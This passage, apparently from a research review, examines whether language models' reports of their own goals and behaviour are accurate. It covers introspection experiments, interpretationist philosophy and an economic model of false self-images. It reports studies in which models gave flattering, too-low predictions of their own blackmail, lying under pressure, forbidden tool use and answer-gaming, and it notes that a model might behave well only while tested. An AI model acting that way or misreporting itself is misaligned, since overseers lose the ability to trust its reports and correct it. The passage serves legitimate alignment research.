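Comparing large and small commercial models can't settle this, because they probably differ in goals as well as capacity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests a better method. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights on various attributes, then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each one. The reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people prefer doesn't explain the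 result. The fine-tuned models chose and reported in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

Researchers could give the same set of weights to models of different sizes, check from their choices that each had really acquired them, and have the models brief helpers. They could then make mistakes about some weights much more costly than mistakes about others. Suppose a goal has two equally uncertain weights, and an error about one does 16 times as much harm as an equal error about the other. An agent that used its capacity as well as possible would show this pattern:

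| Bits available | Error remaining on the costly weight | Error remaining on the cheap weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 100% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 6% |

If real models followed this pattern, both views would be partly right. Agents would have compressed self-models, but the distortion would shrink as capacity grew, and the most harmful errors would disappear first. If even the largest models kept making large errors on the weight where mistakes do the most harm, a flattering or inherited self-description would be a better explanation than limited capacity.

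A drop in error would not by itself show that the reports were grounded. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may have taught the models a fact about their preferences, which they then recalled without monitoring how they chose. Researchers could check for this by changing the weights again, as Binder and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and seeing whether the reports changed too. This test would not be conclusive either, because the second round of training could also update the stored fact.

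## The view that there is no definite goal to be wrong about

The compression, inference and discovery views all assume that an agent has a goal, which its self-model can get right or wrong. Some philosophers doubt this. On the no-fact view, people attribute goals to an agent to make sense of its behaviour, and several attributions may work. The agent's model of its own goals is then one more attribution, which can be more or less useful, but there is no hidden goal for it to misdescribe.

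### Goals as interpretations

The no-fact view draws on interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. According to interpretationism, to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational given them. Dennett calls explaining a system's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires "taking the intentional stance". People take this stance towards a chess program when they say it wants to protect its queen, and on Dennett's view they are justified if doing so helps them predict the program's moves.

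Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard apply this idea to AI in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Suppose a mouse keeps heading for a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they argue there is no general way to tell whether the mouse's goal includes it. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits the mouse, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They don't discuss self-models, so extending their conclusion to an agent's view of itself is an inference.

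Looking inside an agent may not settle whether it has a definite goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. But a network's weights determine what it does, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups must reflect a difference in their weights. The classifier may have missed that difference, as they acknowledge.

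Language models are harder to interpret than animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so we can work out what they believe from what they do. We don't know what a language model wants or what it believes. An assistant that drops a correct answer when a user objects may want approval, or it may now believe the user is right.

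Interpretationism also casts doubt on Cushman's description of rationalization as a useful fiction. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish see no sharp line between having a belief and behaving as if one had it. On their account, a woman who jumps back from snakes by instinct already believes, in a minimal sense, that snakes are dangerous. When she puts this into words, she forms a richer kind of belief, which Dennett calls an opinion and Frankish a superbelief. Her explanation may be wrong about what made her jump, but it describes a real pattern in her behaviour.

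This account allows for mistakes. If the woman decided that she had jumped because she liked snakes, she would be describing a pattern that isn't there. Interpretationism therefore doesn't require the claim that a self-model can never be false.

### Errors that follow no goal

The no-fact view would be stronger if AI systems behaved too inconsistently for any goal to describe them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' failures are. They gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

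Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0%. Under one of the formulas for it, a model that picks the right option out of four 70% of the time, and each wrong option 10% of the time, scores 80%.

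The researchers tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

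Making models larger didn't reliably make their errors more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

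These results have drawn criticism. The forum post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever be wrong. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. Long arguments can make more of the options look plausible than short ones can, so the inconsistency may come from the questions rather than the models.

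Even if the results hold, high variance doesn't show that there is no goal. For the model that is right 70% of the time, the best simple description is that it aims for the right answer and often slips. Variance limits how well any description can predict the model, but some descriptions still predict better than others. The researchers also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. In the example, averaging ten answers would cut the incoherence from 80% to 29%, because the noise would mostly cancel out and the model's underlying tendency would remain.

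The no-fact view gets more support from questions without a right answer. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently nearly every time. If a model's choices about its own survival varied this much, it might have no stable goal in that area to represent. But these were answers, not actions, and the researchers note that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

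### Preferences that depend on the question

Whether a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers it may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. The models also chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counted in favour of the values behind it. This gave each model a stated ranking and a revealed ranking. The researchers measured the agreement between them using a correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In some versions, the models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended.

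| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation between agreement and capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 |
| Only when stating values | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

A researcher could therefore report that Llama's values match its choices poorly or well, depending on the format. They could also reach opposite conclusions about whether self-knowledge improves with capability, because only the middle format gave a statistically significant link with capability.

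When neutral answers were available, models gave them in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons between values. A defender of the no-fact view could say that forcing a choice creates preferences that weren't there, but "it depends" can also describe a definite preference. An assistant that protects privacy except when someone's life is in danger has no fixed ranking of privacy and safety, yet its choices are easy to predict. Mahajan and colleagues also left neutral answers out of the rankings, so when models gave many of them in both tasks, few choices remained to compare. The low correlations in that format are therefore weak evidence that the models had no preferences.

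Agreement between a model's self-description and its behaviour also depends on whether both are tested in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) warns that a question about values can act as an instruction, pushing the self-description and the later behaviour in the same direction. When the researchers tested the two in separate conversations and controlled for each model's general style of answering, agreement remained at scale only for honesty and for a test of implicit associations, and a few models accounted for most of it.

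### Accuracy as prediction

One can accept much of the no-fact view and still say that some self-models are wrong. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number by asking how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than chance does. For a single choice between *n* options, the formula is

Goal-directedness = 𝔼[log π(choice)] − log(1/n)

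Here π(choice) is the probability of the agent's actual choice under the proposed goal, after allowing for how competently the agent pursues that goal. If a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

This suggests a standard for self-models, though MacDermott and colleagues don't propose it. An agent's model of its own goals would be wrong to the extent that another equally simple description predicts the agent's choices better across situations. The descriptions must be equally simple because a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation would otherwise predict those choices better than any self-model.

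The agent that buys data cares most about quality, then price, then privacy. Suppose its self-model has room for only two of these goals, each with its true weight. The table shows how many of the agent's choices each self-model would predict correctly.

| Self-model | Ordinary data | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and price | 93% | 74% |
| Quality and privacy | 83% | 88% |

If the agent buys only ordinary data, the self-model "quality and price" is incomplete but not wrong, because no other pair of factors predicts its purchases better, and "quality and privacy" is wrong. If more than about 42% of its purchases are medical records, "quality and privacy" becomes the better self-model. Anyone who calls a self-model accurate therefore has to say which situations they mean.

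The same standard resolves many of the puzzles about the mouse. One can find out whether it wants one particular piece of cheese or any cheese by swapping the piece for another and seeing what the mouse does. If two descriptions predict the same choices in every relevant situation, neither is more accurate than the other. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call a self-model that predicts badly "false" or merely "unhelpful", which matters little to an overseer who has to rely on that model.

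### Faithfulness, grounding and the generic control

One of the three checks that self-reports need is faithfulness, which is how closely a report matches the behaviour it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) measures it as the correlation between the weights a model says it gives to a product's attributes and the weights estimated from its choices. The comparison uses the weights the model acts on, even if its training was meant to teach it others.

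A high correlation between a model's predicted and actual behavior can hide a systematic distortion. Suppose a model gives in to users 30%, 40% and 50% of the time in three subjects but predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is perfect, although every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. This is why Blandfort and Pawar report the average error as well as the correlation.

Grounding concerns what causes a report. Under the test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a report is grounded if it would change when the property it describes changed. A report learned by rote can be faithful without being grounded. A report can also be grounded but inaccurate, like a thermometer that responds to the temperature but always reads three degrees low.

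An agent could pass this test for grounding by reading a log of its own actions, without direct access to how it chooses them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore counts a report as introspective only if the internal state it describes influences the report within the model, not through the model's earlier outputs.

The generic control tests whether a report is about this agent in particular. Blandfort and Pawar ask a model how often it would do something, then ask the same question, with the same information, about "capable AI agents in general". If the general answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well, the answer about itself gives no evidence of special self-knowledge. The control is most informative where models behave differently from each other, because where they all behave alike, a model that knows what is typical also knows what it would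 do.

Blandfort and Pawar also estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor could achieve given the randomness in the measurements. Without this estimate, one might attribute prediction errors caused by that randomness to a poor self-model.

### What prediction leaves out

Two goals can predict the same choices in every situation tested but different choices in a new one. It is also hard to separate means from ends by predicting choices. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a goal only through some intermediate result, it will look at least as directed at the intermediate result as at the goal. For example, an agent might correctly report that it seeks money only to fund research, while its choices might fit the goal of getting money equally well.

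The results also depend on what one measures. If goals can include the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation will appear to pursue perfectly the goal of doing what it does. For a language model, that goal would be to produce the text it produces, which doesn't explain why it produces that text.

An agent may also fail at a task because it is unable to do it rather than unwilling. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem and adds that a system with harmful goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. It proposes combining behavioural tests with measurements of the model's internal representations.

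Finally, describing oneself can be a way to make a commitment. A person who says "I don't smoke" the day after quitting describes their past choices poorly, but saying it may help make it true. Dennett and Frankish think forming an opinion about oneself works partly like this. Language models may be worse at keeping such commitments. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly, many models' choices matched the ranking less well than before.

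## What experiments show about language models' knowledge of their own preferences and behaviour

Researchers have used three main methods to test what language models know about themselves. When researchers ask models to predict their own ordinary behaviour, the models do badly. When researchers teach models new preferences and ask what those are, the models can answer quite accurately under some conditions. Models can also sometimes tell when researchers have altered their internal states.

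### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar ran nine tests on twelve versions of language models. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. Seven of the tests measured sycophancy, academic knowledge, demographic bias, picking wrong answers to earn points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, and harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals were threatened. In the other two tests, the model worked as an airline's customer service agent, and the researchers counted how often it broke the airline's policy and how often it passed the customer to a human.

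Each test covered a range of situations, such as academic subjects in the sycophancy test. The model predicted a rate for each situation, and the researchers correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. The correlation is not affected by any overall tendency to guess too low.

| What the models could see | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
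|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so a model that had seen the questions predicted its own behaviour about equally well whether or not the researchers asked about that model in particular. The other models' answers may have done better partly because averaging removes noise. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem by checking each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53.

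Showing a model a record of its own behaviour in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same records. The six smaller models also read each other's records and predicted no better from their own than from the others', so being the model described gave them no advantage.

The researchers also asked the six smaller models about each other by name. The other five all predicted Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in different subjects better than Llama did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50, compared with Llama's 0.07. On average, though, models predicted themselves and each other about equally well.

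### How much there was to know

Since a test can reveal self-knowledge only where models differ, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour was particular to it:

Self-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the best correlation any predictor could reach. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the share would be 1 − 0.44, or 56%. This is an upper limit on what a model could report, since the model may be unable to detect some of its peculiarities.

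The share was about 4% for academic knowledge, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, so failing to show self-knowledge there is little evidence of lacking it. The share was about 97% for breaking airline policy, but the correlation between models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.11. This result is also hard to interpret. The researchers scored only seven situations, and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, so a model might know its own tendencies and still be unable to predict what a persistent customer would say next.

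Demographic bias is a better test because the self-specific share was 76% and the models had all the information relevant to each decision. Their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.26, as did their predictions about AI agents in general. This test and the sycophancy test did show a small sign of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed the part of the models' behaviour that the average of the other models could predict, the models' answers still correlated with the remainder at 0.15 and 0.21. However, a model would also get this result if it read the questions more carefully than the others did.

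### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change how high its predictions were. The table shows how many percentage points predictions made from a description were above or below the measured rates.

| Behaviour | About itself | About AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Picking wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
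| Using forbidden tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar harms | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Answering correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |

(Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.)

Across the six harmful behaviours, models' predictions for themselves averaged 15 points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. They rated their own accuracy higher than that of other AI agents, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them. On demographic bias, where neither a high nor a low figure is flattering, asking about the model itself rather than AI agents in general made almost no difference. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

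Models predicted almost correctly how often they would pick wrong answers for points, but greatly overestimated how often other AI agents would, so the more flattering prediction was also the more accurate one. They underestimated how often they would use forbidden tools, but self-flattery does not explain most of this error, because they underestimated AI agents in general by almost as much.

The bias may partly reflect how models interpret the question. In a follow-up with the smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers to otherwise identical questions about a typical assistant. The models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked "would you", but to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. People do something similar when they answer "No" to "Do you speed?" to mean that they disapprove of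 speeding.

Some models may also be able to predict their own behaviour better than their usual answers suggest. Llama 4 Maverick normally predicted that it would never use a forbidden tool. When researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same wording did not work on the other models tested, and Maverick's improved predictions could have come from knowledge about AI agents in general rather than about itself.

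### Larger models and extra training

The three frontier models described themselves only slightly more accurately than the smaller models, scoring 0.02 higher on the four tests suitable for this comparison. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the results don't clearly show that self-knowledge improves with capability, though a modest improvement is still possible. Across all twelve model versions, those with more academic knowledge tended to describe themselves more accurately (correlation 0.48), but with so few models this could be chance. When the frontier models saw the exact questions, their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

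Some comparisons also excluded the best-behaved models. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the situations scored, so there was no variation in its behaviour to predict. Its claim that it never would was therefore accurate. But models that often used forbidden tools made the same claim, so the claim was no reason to trust GPT-5.5 more than them.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They measured how often each model answered yes to various groups of questions, then trained it to predict those rates. The models became much better at predicting a related tendency, which was how much more readily they endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". For Llama, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the tendency itself, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama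 and 5 in Gemma, so Llama's predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

The improvement mostly did not extend to other behaviours. Some models predicted their demographic bias better after training, partly because the training had made them more like other models. Models did not consistently improve at predicting their sycophancy or academic knowledge. The researchers also trained models to predict features of a single response, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its behaviour across situations hardly improved (the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19).

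Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model reads a prompt, its computation already contains information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But no single computation contains a tendency that spans many situations. Such a tendency exists only in the model's weights, as a disposition to respond differently in different situations. Training can teach the model a fact about the tendency but can't connect the model's report to the tendency itself. If this is right, language models may have no existing representation of their own goals to compress. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this hypothesis by examining the models' internals.

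### Teaching a model preferences nobody could guess

A model can often predict its ordinary behaviour from knowing what AI assistants are like. To avoid this problem, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with random preferences. The models' reports of these preferences correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Training the models to explain their choices made the reports more accurate, even for some decisions the experiment had not taught them.

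Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the open-weight Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They created 100 characters, each with preferences about one kind of thing. Prometheus, for example, chooses hotels by distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. A hotel's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how far the hotel is along that attribute's range. For example, guest rating might have a weight of 80 and noise a weight of −100. If two hotels differed only in that one was higher on rating by 25% of the range and noisier by 30% of the range, that hotel would gain 20 points for rating but lose 30 for noise, so Prometheus would choose the quieter one.

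In training, the models saw pairs of options and the correct choice, but never the weights or any description of them. The researchers then estimated each model's actual weights from its choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Match between choices and taught weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
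| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them. Then its descriptions became accurate, although nothing in its training rewarded accurate descriptions.

Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative correlations, which means they tended to report the opposite of what drove their choices. This is hard to explain, because reports based on common sense about hotels and washing machines should have been unrelated to the random weights, giving a correlation near zero.

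Reports do not always become accurate late in training. Atkinson and colleagues chose the 32-billion-parameter run from 15 sets of training settings, partly because its reports were accurate. When they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4 models, the reports either improved along with the choices or remained poor, and only the 31-billion-parameter model ever produced strongly accurate ones. The gap between choices and reports also mostly disappeared when the Qwen model could reason before answering, and its reports were then fairly accurate throughout training. This result, from a single run, suggests that the model had the information earlier in training but couldn't use it in an immediate answer.

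These preferences belonged to characters, so the model might know Prometheus's taste in hotels without knowing its own preferences. They were also far simpler than most real goals. Unlike ordinary behaviour, though, the experiment gives researchers a known set of weights that differ from what anyone would expect.

### Where the preferences are stored

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. Atkinson and colleagues removed what training had added to the 32-billion-parameter model, a few layers at a time, and observed how its choices and reports changed. In the later version, which reported accurately, the preferences seemed to be stored five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if it appears in an early enough layer.

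One experiment taught preferences to a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. When all the layers were trained, the model couldn't report these preferences accurately. When only the first 10, 15 or 20 were trained, its reports became much more accurate, and its choices still matched the taught preference weights at 0.75 or better. Training only later layers produced reports that were useless or in the wrong direction, so the number of trained layers can't explain the improvement.

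The researchers also looked for a way to recognise accurate reporters without reading their reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, using the same new character and the same data for both models in a pair. One started from the earlier, inaccurate version of the 32-billion-parameter model, and the other from the later, accurate version. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to its choices and to its reports. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

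This is evidence that the accurate reports were grounded, since the same parts of the model helped produce both the choices and the descriptions of them. A further test supported this. The researchers switched on only the parts that contributed most to one task and measured how well the model did the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their performance. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. A low score could even come from a model that gives the right answer for unrelated reasons.

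### Noticing a change inside

Researchers can also know the right answer in advance by injecting a concept into a model themselves. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded Claude's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern representing that word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

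To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models Lindsey tested essentially never claimed to notice an injected thought. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

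Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on goals, because it tested what a model thinks it meant to do. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had intended to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word and explain why. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a grounded report should. But when Claude said it had meant the word, it was wrong, much like the explanations people gave in the choice-blindness experiments.

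*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that models could pass the injection test by noticing that something is odd, without recognising that anyone has changed their activations. The researchers added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could both distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but they often described the new trials as injections too. When the researchers explicitly offered both as answers, neither model could reliably tell injections from the new trials. The Claude models might have done better, but the researchers couldn't alter their activations.

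The same paper casts doubt on a separate line of experiments, in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label. The models had apparently been classifying the text, which didn't require them to examine their own activations.

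*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* made the injection test harder to pass by merely noticing something odd. It injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to identify the position. Three open-weight models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They could not locate random patterns of the same size, so they were not just responding to a large disturbance. However, the test used the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models also raised false alarms. In one version of the test, Llama reported a change in 87% of unaltered texts.

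The researchers then traced how the model produces these reports. A small group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position it names. When the researchers restored the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore contain accurate information about itself and fail to report it.

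*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar process, in which some of the model's features respond to an injection and switch off later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This pattern is weak in a model trained only to predict text and becomes prominent after further training. The paper reports that training on preferences between pairs of responses, a common way to improve assistants, makes detection reliable. This fits Lindsey's finding that models without such further training had no net success at detecting injections. As with the taught preferences, models seem to have gained some ability to report on themselves from training that served another purpose.

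### When the question changes the answer

Models' reports of their internal states look less reliable in ordinary use, when nothing has been injected. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'. Song and colleagues propose that a report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. This standard is demanding, but it matches an overseer's reason for asking a model about itself, which is to get information that is harder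 to get from outside.

Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight open-weight models hold conversations and rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. The researchers also estimated each state from the models' activations. The rating question moved these estimates by about three standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the last reply. Even where a rating was clearly related to the state before the question, that state explained only 2% of the rating's variation. The state measured after the question explained 13.6%.

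The ratings had some connection to the activations. For example, when Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations towards happiness, the happiness rating usually rose. But a rating was often more closely related to one of the other states than to the one it was supposed to describe, and larger models did no better than small ones. A question about a model's goals might similarly bring up whatever the model associates with being asked about them.

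One reason for these failures may be that ordinary training never shows a model its internal states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) tested this by training models to report facts about their own processing. Some models send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts, called experts, and have no obvious way of identifying which ones they used. In one of these models, a random guess would be right 1 time in 256. The models quickly learned to answer such questions without becoming less capable. Some failures of self-knowledge may therefore come from a lack of training rather than a lack of capacity.

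### What the results imply for the four views

The compression view predicts that an agent with little capacity to represent itself will describe a typical agent. Blandfort and Pawar found something close to this, but a model with no self-model would give the same generic answers. The reports would favour compression over that explanation only if they contained some information about the individual model, and more of it where it was useful. Models' direct descriptions of themselves did not clearly improve predictions beyond what the average of the other models provided.

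The taught preferences allow a rough check on whether a lack of capacity could explain inaccurate reports. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of *r*, each carries −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) bits of information about the other. By this measure, the choices of Atkinson and colleagues' earlier model carried about 0.8 bits about each taught weight, but its reports carried only 0.05 bits about the weights behind its choices. The later version's reports carried 0.84 bits. Both versions had the same number of parameters and needed to describe only five weights per character, so lack of storage can't explain the poor reports.

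The compression view could still hold if making a preference available for reporting is the resource-intensive part. The finding that preferences must be stored early enough suggests that access can be a problem. But nobody has shown that better access would have made the model worse at anything else, so there is no evidence that its inaccurate reports were an efficient compromise.

The experiments with behavioural records give the inference view some support. If a model learns about itself the way an outsider would, reading its own record should give it no special advantage, and models gained none. The flattering bias fits the version of this view in which agents benefit from mistaken beliefs about themselves. But the bias could also arise because training rewards modest claims about misbehaviour, or because models answer "would you" questions by stating a policy. None of the experiments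 changed which answer would benefit the model, so they can't separate these explanations.

The frontier models' results are discouraging for the discovery view, but the experiments with taught preferences are more encouraging, since only the largest models reported their preferences accurately. Size may help a model describe a preference that takes five numbers to state without helping it describe a tendency that depends on thousands of situations. The models also had little reason to look for their own goals. Their accuracy seems to have been a by-product of training, which is different from a capable agent working out what it wants because it needs to know.

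The no-fact view fits the taught preferences poorly, because the 32-billion-parameter model's choices followed definite weights, which it at first reported incorrectly and later reported mostly correctly. The view is more plausible for ordinary behaviour, where no one has taught the model a simple set of weights that would explain its choices.

None of these experiments varied how much a mistaken self-model would harm the agent. Blandfort and Pawar changed the wording of questions and how easily a model could deny its answer, but a wrong prediction never made a model worse at its task. In the work on taught preferences, models made choices and reported their preferences in separate conversations, so a wrong report about Prometheus never led to a worse choice of hotel. The compression and discovery views both imply that errors should shrink as they become more harmful to the agent, and that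 prediction remains untested.

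## What a mistaken self-model does to the stability of goals

A mistaken self-model doesn't necessarily change what an agent pursues. The simulated bird that ate more by seeking novelty would have kept doing so whatever it believed about itself. The error matters when the agent uses its self-model, for example to plan, to settle a conflict between its motives or to build another agent. The error also has to last long enough to do harm, and one might expect an agent that watches its own behaviour to correct it.

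### Why experience may not correct the error

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, show mathematically how a false self-image can persist through any amount of experience. The agent in their model remembers what it did but not why, and it never doubts its view of its own motives. When its behaviour surprises it, the agent changes its beliefs about something else.

One of their examples is a student who goes to too many parties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each further party in a month is worth one point less than the last. The student then attends this many:

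parties = fun − weight × harm

*Fun* is the student's estimate of how enjoyable that month's parties will be, the average of a general belief about parties and an impression of the ones on offer. *Harm* is the later damage from each party, and *weight* is how much the student cares about that damage when deciding. Parties are really worth 10 on average, and the harm is 5. The student's true weight is 0.6, but the student believes it is 0.8.

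1. At first, the student correctly believes that parties are worth 10. The student expects to attend 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 a month, but attends 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7.
2. Later, the student remembers going to seven parties but not how appealing they had seemed. Someone with a weight of 0.8 would have gone to seven only if that month's parties had looked like 12, so the student concludes that they did.
3. The same thing happens every month, and the general belief rises from 10 to 12.
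4. The student's estimate in a typical month is now 11, halfway between 12 and 10, so the student attends 11 − 3 = 8 parties. The student also expects 12 − 4 = 8, so there are no more surprises.

A student who knew the true weight would have gone on attending seven. The false self-image has therefore made the behaviour worse while making the student's predictions perfect. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication. It breaks down when circumstances change, as when the harm of each party doubles:

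| | Parties expected | Parties attended |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 7 |
| After long experience | 8 | 8 |
| Just after the harm doubles | 4 | 5 |
| After long experience of the greater harm | 6 | 6 |

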